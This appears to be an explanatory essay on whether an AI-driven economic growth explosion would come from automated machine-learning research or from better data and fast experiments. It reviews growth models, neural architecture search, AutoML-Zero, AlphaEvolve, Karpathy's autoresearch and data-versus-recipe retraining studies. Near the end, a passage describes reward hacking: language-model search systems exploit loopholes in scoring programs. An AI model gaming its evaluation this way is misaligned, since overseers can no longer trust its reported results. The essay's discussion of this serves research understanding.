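# Would an economic growth explosion from AI come from automated machine learning research or from better data and faster experiments?

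## What a growth explosion is and the two accounts of what would drive it

A growth explosion is a rise in yearly economic growth to about ten times today's rate or more. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, so this would mean growth of about 30% or more. Some economists and AI researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause one this century, but they disagree about what would start it. Some expect it to start with AI systems that propose, test and select better methods of machine learning, the techniques computers use to learn from examples. This is the automated search account. Others think it depends on curated data, training tasks and quick results from experiments, which is the data and feedback account.

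An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in a little over two and a half years. After a decade, the slower economy is about a third larger, and the faster one is nearly fourteen times its original size.

The 30% threshold comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made the definition stricter in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* by requiring world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a quick recovery from a crash does not count.

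Growth like that would be a sharp break from recent experience. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the experts in a survey that Davidson examined expected much the same until 2100. Nobody had asked them about explosive growth, however, or shown them figures from before 1900. Over the longer record, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Which of these trends to extend depends on why growth sped up and why it stopped speeding up.

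### The ideas loop

Davidson explains both with a feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. For most of history, a better farming method meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children, some of whom had ideas of their own. The loop is powerful because everyone can use the same idea at once. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools should produce about twice as much. But the larger population also comes up with new ideas that make each worker and tool more productive, so output more than doubles and can then support an even larger population.

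Around 1880 the loop weakened because people in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to extra people. The number of researchers kept rising, but new ideas became harder to find. These two trends roughly cancelled out, and growth settled at a steady rate. On this theory, growth should slow as population growth slows, and Davidson considers stagnation this century as plausible as an explosion.

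AI could close the loop again, because companies can use output to build more AI workers, which they cannot do with people. More ideas would raise output, more output would fund more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. For this to work, AI has to substitute well for people in both research and ordinary production. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the new AI workforce alone could push growth past 30% a year, without any new ideas, if a system able to do one person's job cost about $15,000 and society saved a fifth of its income. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Some economists, though, think institutions matter more to growth than the number of people at work, and the figures for ancient output are unreliable.

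### How developers make a model

The AI worker in this loop would probably be developed from today's large language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program adjusts these numbers to reduce the model's errors in predicting a large body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the successful behaviour more likely. A simulated task with its grader is called a reinforcement learning environment.

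Training on human data has to come before reinforcement learning. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, point out that a model without this grounding would fail every task, and so would never receive a reward to learn from. Many developers now add a stage between the two, in which the model studies large amounts of worked reasoning written by other AI systems. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said in a September 2026 discussion that this stage brings a model about 80% of the way to its final form, as Zhang Yaqi reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"). Millidge explained that reinforcement learning then works so well because it gives the model a single clean signal, right or wrong. Imitation makes the model match every word of an example, including the words that do not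 matter.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system's capability as the joint product of compute, methods and data, so a shortage of one can hold back the gains from the others. Compute is the computing power developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Methods determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Data determines what there is for a system to learn, and it includes expert demonstrations and training environments as well as text.

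Researchers track improvements in method by measuring algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. The term commonly also covers gains from better data, which is one reason the two accounts are hard to tell apart in the statistics.

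Finding improvements also takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models. The other 90% was experimental compute, which is used for trial runs.

### The automated search account

The account goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

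Cunningham and colleagues object that the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if progress is limited by some other input, the process can fizzle out even when machines do all the design.

Modern proponents of the view accept this and argue about quantities. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. If efficiency kept improving at its current pace after full automation, that workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

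*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the same ideas loop inside a data centre, where gains in efficiency, meaning more research from each unit of compute, act like population growth for automated researchers. The paper treats gains in capability separately, as a rise in the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Adding researchers can make up for lower capability only up to a point. The paper rejects as implausible any model in which enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the early work on OpenAI's GPT models.

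In a software intelligence explosion, AI research on software would make AI progress accelerate without any growth in hardware. The explosion would still have to reach the rest of the economy, and *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how it might. The automated researchers would discover a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. A trained network transfers poorly from one task to another, but a learning method often transfers well. The program AlphaZero, for example, mastered both chess and Go with the same method. Collecting data on each job would then take only months, since a thousand people recording their work for four months would produce over 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.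 In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, by much the same route.

In the automated-research account, a better training method would produce more and better AI researchers, which would discover further methods faster. Those methods would lead to AI that can learn any job from a few examples. This AI would automate work across the economy, and GDP would grow much faster.

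### The data and feedback account

Erdil and colleagues start from the same weakness, that models trained by reinforcement learning do well on narrow tasks and transfer poorly to others. They call this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem" and compare it to pretraining. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text that existed in 1980, however much compute they had, because there was too little of it. In their view, the records and practice tasks for whole occupations were similarly scarce in 2025. They propose training models on data from professionals at work, then letting them practise in environments far richer than the existing ones.

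Those environments are hard to build, mainly because grading is hard to automate. A program can check whether new code passes a set of tests, but it is much harder for one to check whether the code will be easy to maintain or will suit a customer who could not say exactly what they wanted. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, so they have a commercial interest in the diagnosis.

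AI would raise GDP by automating ordinary work. Mercor (2025), another company with a stake in the matter, compares filing a tax return, which people pay for repeatedly, with teaching a model to file tax returns, which they pay for only once. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that spending on research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and that employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Automating everything else should therefore be worth more than automating research. Estimates of what research contributes are uncertain, and Epoch AI concedes that the data may understate it, but doubts that correcting for this would reverse the result.

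In this chain, developers train AI on recorded expert work and graded tasks until it can do a job reliably. Its use then spreads across the economy and raises output. The added output pays for more chips and for data on further jobs, which leads to much faster GDP growth.

So a person can reject the intelligence explosion and still expect a growth explosion. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* reports that in a 2025 interview, Erdil and Besiroglu called an intelligence explosion implausible but expected the economy to double every year or two, which means growth of 41% to 100% a year. The gap between the camps has since narrowed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel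 Kokotajlo, put the chance above 50%.

### Where the accounts overlap

An AI system that designs better training tasks is both automating research and improving data. Chan and colleagues count better data and training environments among the "software advances" that could drive an intelligence explosion. Forethought expects AI systems to write their own demonstrations, tests and environments, and acknowledges that much of the measured progress in methods may actually have come from better data.

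Forethought also says that the search itself would create a need for data. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design they run on, from millions of posts and programs that people have written about it. A design that an AI system invented last week would have no such literature, so the AI would have to write it. Forethought thinks that this and other data problems would slow a software intelligence explosion, but probably by no more than a factor of two.

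Automated search in turn depends on having a measure by which to judge results. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten, another speaker in the discussion that Zhang reported, separates research towards a clear, measurable goal from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example of the second is Radford's decision to train a model to predict the next word of huge amounts of text, which no optimisation process had led to. Chan and colleagues think AI research is well placed for search, because AI agents can change something, run a test and quickly see whether it helped. In biology the feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive.

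The remaining dispute is over how AI will come to learn efficiently. Erdil and colleagues agree that present learning methods are much less efficient than the human brain. They expect the ability to learn on the job to emerge from training on enough rich and varied environments. Forethought expects automated researchers to find a better learning method, which would then reduce the need for data. Nobody has yet demonstrated either outcome.

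### Three questions that people often run together

People debating the two accounts often conflate three questions: where past gains in AI came from, what AI can automate next, and what limits growth outside AI laboratories. Answering one does not settle the others.

Some experiments with retrained models suggest that better data produced most of the past gains. Even if that is right, future progress might not depend on human experts, because AI could take over producing the data. If better methods produced most of the gains instead, that would not show that AI can automate the search for new ones, because people may have found the best methods through judgement that AI systems still lack.

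Automating AI research also doesn't guarantee economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI methods, from broad capabilities, which produce value across the economy. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities, so it could accelerate while economic output barely grew if AI became superb at optimising code but stayed mediocre at most other jobs. Chan and colleagues note that even if AI surpassed people at everything, new technologies might still have to wait for physical experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

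## Breakthrough dates and neural architecture search, two early tests

If a shortage of data holds AI back, breakthroughs should come soon after the right dataset appears, however old the method is. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay published on the website Edge in 2016, Alexander Wissner-Gross looked for this pattern in six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years. For each one, he counted the years since the publication of the main algorithm and the years since the release of the main dataset.

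| Year | Breakthrough | Main algorithm | Age (years) | Main dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005 | Google translates Arabic and Chinese into English | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from the web and news pages | 0 |
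| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and other sources | 1 |
| 2014 | Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| 2015 | Google DeepMind's software matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |
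| | **Average** | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

The algorithms' ages add up to 109 years and the datasets' ages to 16. Wissner-Gross concluded that data might have been the limiting factor. On this view, useful algorithms often sit in the literature until a large, high-quality dataset is available, so prioritizing datasets might speed up breakthroughs about tenfold. He thought prioritizing them might also be a simpler way to make AI safe.

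### Problems with the count

The table dates an algorithm from the first publication of the general idea, but it can date a dataset from its latest update. Watson's documents count as one year old because they had been updated the year before, although Wikipedia began in 2001. In five of the six cases (all but Deep Blue), Wissner-Gross describes the method as a "variant" of an older algorithm but gives it the older algorithm's age. GoogLeNet, for example, was a new network design in 2014, but the table lists it as a 25-year-old convolutional network.

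This choice could explain the whole result. If all five variants were as new as the breakthroughs that used them, the average age of the methods would be 2.3 years, slightly less than that of the datasets. A fair average is somewhere between 2.3 and 18.2 years, depending on how much the variants mattered, which can't be determined from dates alone.

All six cases are also successes, and Wissner-Gross picked them for their publicity. Finding out whether new datasets tend to bring breakthroughs would require counting the datasets that led nowhere as well. The order of events can also mislead, because a team with a promising method will often collect data for it. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as the breakthrough.

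The essay mentions hardware only in passing. Computers became many thousands of times faster between 1989 and 2014, and no 1989 machine could have trained a network on 1.5 million images. IBM built special chips for Deep Blue. A hardware column would probably show short gaps too, so the short gaps for data do not establish that data, rather than hardware, was the bottleneck.

Unlike the other five cases, the Atari case is better evidence for the value of fast feedback than for the value of curated data. The Arcade Learning Environment is a reinforcement learning environment, a set of games that a program can play for a score, rather than a collection of examples.

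Wissner-Gross also suggested that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough, with the right data, for machines to pass standardised exams or write long compositions at a human level within a few years. Language models did learn to pass such exams, but they used the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and far more compute than anyone was using in 2016. According to his own table, Google already had 1.8 trillion tokens of text in 2005, twelve years before the Transformer. For language models, a huge body of text came before the network design, which is the reverse of his pattern.

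### Morris's four breakthroughs

The AI researcher Jack Morris thinks the Transformer was replaceable. In *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, an essay that the magazine Freethink reprinted in 2025, he lists four breakthroughs behind modern language models and ties each to a new source of data:

- Deep neural networks took off in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image recognition competition using ImageNet.
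- The Transformer, from 2017, let developers train on the text of the web.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he dates to an OpenAI paper of 2022, let them train on people's judgements of which answers are good.
- Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learned from verifiers, which are programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

The underlying methods were much older. The usual way to train a model to predict text goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the relevant kind of reinforcement learning to 1992. Morris argues that without AlexNet or the Transformer, researchers would probably have found another network that could learn from the same data. He cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network in hundreds of ways, until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same text.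 He thinks this hints at a limit on what any model can learn from a given dataset.

That example is weaker than Morris makes it. Two carefully tuned designs performed equally well, but one of them needed a year of work on the method to get there, so the result hardly shows that methods don't matter. His list has a similar problem. The web was full of text long before 2017, and compilers have existed since the 1950s, but developers only later had the methods and enough compute to learn from them at scale. That fits Cunningham and colleagues' view that capability is a joint product of compute, methods and data, whereas Morris credits data alone.

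Morris does accept that research has made models cheaper. His examples include FlashAttention, a 2022 technique for using a chip's memory better, and Muon, a 2024 method for adjusting a network during training. Savings like these matter to the automated search account, but human researchers developed both techniques. Researchers had been trying to automate this kind of search long before either appeared.

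### Neural architecture search, 2016 to 2019

A neural network's architecture is its layout: how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how they connect. In 2016 two researchers at Google Brain, Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network to design others. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The loop had four steps:

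1. A small network called the controller writes a description of a new network, one choice at a time. The layers use filters, small grids of numbers that slide across the image, and for each layer the controller picks a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64).
2. A program builds this network and trains it on 45,000 images.
3. The program tests it on another 5,000 images. The accuracy, cubed, becomes the controller's reward.
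4. The program adjusts the controller so that the choices behind good rewards become more likely, and the loop starts again.

For a batch of m networks, the adjustment in the last step is (1/m) Σ (Rₖ − b) ∇ log P(aₖ), where Rₖ is the reward for network k, b is a running average of earlier rewards, and P(aₖ) is the probability the controller gave to that network's list of choices. Changing the controller in the direction ∇ log P(aₖ) makes that list more likely. The adjustment moves the controller in this direction if the network's reward is above the average, and in the opposite direction if it is below.

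The search used a great deal of computing power. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks in total, 800 at a time on 800 graphics chips. Later surveys differ on how long this took, with *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) giving two weeks and *AutoML* (2019) giving 28 days. Even two weeks on 800 chips equals about 30 years on one chip.

The search's best design had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which made the network about five times as large and cut the error to 3.65%. The closest comparable human design had an error rate of 3.74%, and a more refined version of it reached 3.46%. So the search roughly matched the best human work, with some human help at the end. Letting the controller also choose how far each filter moves at a time raised the error from 5.50% to 6.01%, because there were more possibilities to search.

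Zoph and Le also searched for a better recurrent cell, the unit that language models of the time applied to each word in turn. The controller tried about 15,000 of roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. On a standard collection of English text, the best one reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 66.0 to 62.4. It also slightly improved a Google translation system whose settings engineers had tuned for a different cell. But a year later the Transformer did away with recurrent cells altogether, and no sequence of choices open to the controller could have led to it.

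Much of the search machinery later proved unnecessary. Zoph and Le had found their controller clearly better than random choice. But *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested random search more fairly, stopping unpromising networks early so that the same compute covered more designs. On CIFAR-10, random search reached an error rate of 2.85%, against a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading method that had cut the search to about ten hours on one chip. On text the two were almost equal, with perplexities of 56.4 for random search and 56.3 for ENAS. DARTS, the best method at the time, still did better, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

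Li and Talwalkar also looked at twelve papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018. None provided all the code, settings and random seeds needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best network from what was probably a single run, so a lucky run could look like a better method.

Random search did well because people had already done much of the design. They chose the building blocks and the ways to combine them, and most combinations worked reasonably well. A better search method still had some room to improve on random search. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used a collection of networks that other researchers had already trained, so the best one was known. After trying 2,000 networks, random search averaged 93.66% accuracy, while the best network scored 94.18%. The paper calls this a large margin, though it is only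 about half a percentage point.

The pattern still held in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), where a language model set up the space of possible networks. Within that space, random search and an evolutionary method each won on three of six tasks. The language model's main contribution was apparently to fill the space with good candidates, which people had done in 2016.

### AutoML-Zero, 2020

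Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed most of this human help in *AutoML-Zero*. Their system at Google searched for whole learning algorithms, built from 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. The search started from empty programs. In each cycle, it deleted the oldest program, picked a few others at random, copied the best of them and made a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction.

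Good programs are extremely rare in a space this open. Only about one random program in ten million fit a simple linear relationship as well as the standard method did. Evolutionary search found such programs five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. Random search found no good programs for data with more complicated patterns.

Evolutionary search did rediscover some important ideas. In one experiment, Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a small neural network needs, and used such a network to label the data. The search produced both the network and backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each number in a network. In a larger experiment with fewer restrictions, programs had to tell two classes of small photographs apart. The best evolved program was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22%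 for a simple two-layer network designed by people.

The programs also adapted to the task. With only 80 training examples, evolution added random noise, which helps prevent a model from memorising its data, in 8 of 30 runs. With 800 examples, it did so in none. But researchers already knew this and the other main techniques that the paper highlights. AutoML-Zero showed that a search with little human guidance could find ideas that had taken people decades, but the search did not find a better way to train the leading models of 2020.

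One reason is that its programs could not express convolution, the main operation in most image networks of the time. Another is that the search depended on tests that needed very little computing power. To try up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, the researchers shrank each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Searching the designs of full-sized networks this way would have needed far too much computing power.

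So by 2020, researchers could search either a small space that people had filled with good designs, where random choice did nearly as well as other search methods, or a vast space with few good designs, which was practical only on toy problems.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors, 2025 to 2026

Language models offered a way around this choice, because a model that has learned from a great deal of code and research can propose sensible changes to almost any program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that works this way. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that runs any version and returns one or more scores. The system prompts Google's Gemini models with some earlier versions and their scores, and the models reply with edits. The system applies the edits, runs the new program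 and saves it with its scores for use in later prompts.

AlphaEvolve is far less restricted than the 2016 controller, since it can change hundreds of lines of code in any programming language. Its proposals are also much better. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used smaller language models, needed millions of proposals, but AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. The test of a single proposal can therefore run for up to 100 hours of computing time. When Novikov and colleagues left out the earlier programs, the background information in the prompt or the larger language models, the results got worse. In their tests, the system also did better with better language models.

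Google used AlphaEvolve to improve its own systems:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's data centres, which would otherwise sit idle.
- A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. Tuning such code had taken engineers months, and AlphaEvolve did it in days.
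- Changes to low-level code made FlashAttention 32% faster in one widely used model.

The second result is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, because Gemini helped to speed up its own training. But the saving was only 1%. The figures imply that this part of the code took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved much more than that. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of a 700-fold fall over seven years in the compute needed to match GPT-2 is equivalent to about 1% every four days. The measures are not quite the same, but a 1% saving is clearly a small part of normal progress, and there would have to be many more like it to make a difference.

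*AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's review of the system's first year, reports that engineers now regularly use the system to optimise the design of Google's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing fast temporary storage, a task that had previously taken people months. Some outside companies saw much larger gains, presumably because their code had more room for improvement than Google's. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made certain models of molecules about four times faster to train and run. Gains like these come from catching up with good practice, and most companies can make them only once.

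Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The best-known successor is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first employees, released in March 2026. Its AI agent repeatedly edits a 630-line program for training a small language model and runs a short experiment after each edit. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model 11% faster to train.

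Critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented older methods of automated search. He replied that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, from the same month, tested something close to this claim by using autoresearch to tune hyperparameters, the settings people fix before training, such as how much each step changes the model. With a fixed list of settings, older search methods consistently beat the language models. Letting the models edit the code narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

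The language models had trouble keeping track of what they had already tried, while the older methods used no knowledge of machine learning. A hybrid of the two, called Centaur, did best, even with a very small language model. So Karpathy was wrong about this task, at least with the models of early 2026. But the older methods were made for tuning a list of settings. They can't invent a new setting or rewrite the training program, and he was praising the freedom to do those things.

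### What the searches left out

Neural architecture search changed only the layout of the network. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that it did not search for better training schedules, loss functions (which define what counts as an error) or ways of altering the training images. Every candidate also learned from the same photographs or text, so these experiments can't show whether searching for better data would have gained more than searching for better designs.

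AlphaEvolve can work on anything, including data, that a user can express as code and score automatically. Google DeepMind lists synthetic data generation among its uses but gives no measured results. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot perform experiments that people have to carry out by hand. It also needs a person to choose the problem and decide what counts as success.

The time and money a test takes matter as much as what it tests. AlphaEvolve could quickly time a piece of Gemini's training code on real chips. Finding out whether a new training method would produce a better Gemini could require training one, which is too expensive to do thousands of times. Karpathy proposes searching with small models and trying the best ideas on larger and larger ones. His 20 improvements carried over to a larger model, but that model was still small. He expects the same approach to work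 at the leading laboratories, where the code is vastly more complicated.

A score that is easy to compute also has to be trustworthy. Google's engineers tested the new scheduling rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and checked the savings again after putting it to use. For the matrix multiplications, AlphaEvolve could change how the work was divided but not the underlying calculation, so speeding it up could not make the result wrong.

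Machine learning experiments are often noisier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between a standard probe and the best possible performance. But the scores that guided the search were noisy, so some programs scored well partly by luck, and the improvement on fresh test data was smaller than the scores suggested.

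A search can also find flaws in the scoring and score well without doing what the task was meant to require, which is known as reward hacking. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a geometry problem, warns that the system optimises whatever the scoring program measures. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) advises users to write an "unhackable evaluator" by hand and to deal with unusual cases in advance, since language models exploit loopholes.

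How much work this takes depends on the problem. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the team applied the system to more than 50 open problems in mathematics and set up most experiments within hours. A short program can usually check whether a mathematical construction meets the definition. The system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system for mathematical discovery, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results.

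## Retraining old models on new data, 2019 to 2025

The automated searches did not settle whether better methods or better data have improved language models more. Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Forecasters usually measure how much AI has improved, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and credit the rest to algorithms. Millidge thought they should divide the rest between algorithms and data.

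Millidge's main example was Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. He said its design and training set-up are practically identical to those of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, yet it does vastly better on tests. He attributed almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of AI-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it similar to the tests. He suspected that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but tests don't cover these. On this view, part of the progress reflects preparation for the tests rather than greater general ability.

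Millidge wrote from experience and offered few measurements. He also acknowledged some real advances in method, above all reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and thought methods had begun to matter more by 2025. To settle whether data or methods contributed more, he proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute each time, and he expected the newer data to make the larger difference.

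### How much progress there is to explain

The remainder is large, but nobody knows how large. Epoch AI collected estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability. The central estimates, which mostly concern pretraining, range from 3-fold to 20-fold, with error ranges from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch AI's own best guess, which also covers later stages of training, is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

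Researchers get these figures in two ways. Some choose a level of ability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure the trend. With only a few models, this can produce nonsense. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

Others fit an equation that relates ability to compute and date. This usually assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make one well-known estimate up to nine times slower. The equations also tend to assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which found gains of four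 to eight times a year for two families of Llama models, makes this assumption because there was too little data to test it.

Epoch AI also finds the high estimates hard to reconcile with the changes developers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10 times a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between them, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that gain. Researchers have run experiments on two other explanations Epoch AI suggests, better data and a few methods whose benefits grow with the amount of compute.

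### The Patel and Han experiment

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a larger version of the test that Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe, meaning the network's design and training method, and one public dataset. The first recipe was GPT-2's, and the last came from OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, is a much larger selection from scrapes of the whole web. Its makers chose the pages with a classifier, a small program that predicts which pages will most improve a model.

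Patel and Han trained combinations of these recipes and datasets on five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Training takes about 6ND FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The same budget can therefore train a large network on few tokens or a small one on many. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best balance between network size and number of tokens.

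Patel and Han scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, and converted the scores into compute multipliers. Language models are usually compared by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. Patel and Han could not use it because loss depends on the text, which the experiment changed.

To find a compute multiplier, a researcher plots scores against compute for the old method and for the new one. The next step is to pick a score and see how much compute each curve needs to reach it. The multiplier is

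M = C_old / C_new, where S_old(C_old) = S_new(C_new).

S is the score a method reaches with compute C. If models need 10¹⁹ FLOPs to reach a certain score when trained on the old data, and 8.3 × 10¹⁷ when trained on the new data, the multiplier is 12.

The answer depends on how well the researcher knows the curves. *LeRoPE* (2026), which measures a change to the Transformer the same way but using loss, warns that drawing straight lines between widely spaced training runs overstates the multiplier. The true curve lies below the line, so the old method appears to need more compute than it does. The paper's runs were at least ten times apart in compute, while Patel and Han's budgets were only about three times apart.

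Their results for the six years were as follows:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute multiplier | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 times |
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 times |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 times |

Patel and Han report that the data multiplier is 3.24 times the recipe multiplier. Since multipliers compound, counting doublings is probably fairer. Better data produced about 3.6 doublings of efficiency and better recipes about 1.9, so data contributed roughly two thirds of the doublings, which would have won Millidge his bet, at least for small models.

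### Why the gains do not multiply to 44

The last row of the table looks wrong. If better data cuts the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and a better recipe cuts the remainder by a factor of 3.7, together they should cut it by a factor of 44. But a gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to a factor of only about 15 over six years.

Measurement noise probably does not explain this. Patel and Han put the joint yearly gain between 1.49 and 1.65, which compounds to between 11 and 20 over six years. Even the lowest values in their separate ranges for data and recipes multiply to about 26, which is above the top of the joint range.

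The gap is more puzzling because improvements from recipes and datasets seemed almost independent. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Predicting each score as a fixed bonus for the recipe plus a fixed bonus for the dataset explained 88% of the variation.

However, adding points to a score is equivalent to multiplying compute only if every tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount. If the curve is steeper at small budgets, a second improvement of the same number of points saves a smaller proportion of compute. The remaining 12% of the variation also matters, because it could be concentrated in the combination of the newest recipe with the newest data, which determines the joint gain. Patel and Han trained each combination only once, so they could not separate a real interaction from luck.

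A similar shortfall appears when researchers change only the methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the gains from several improvements separately. Those gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements gave only 7.9 when combined. The researchers suspect that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so putting one old part back would do more damage than that part did in an old model, making its replacement look more valuable than it was.

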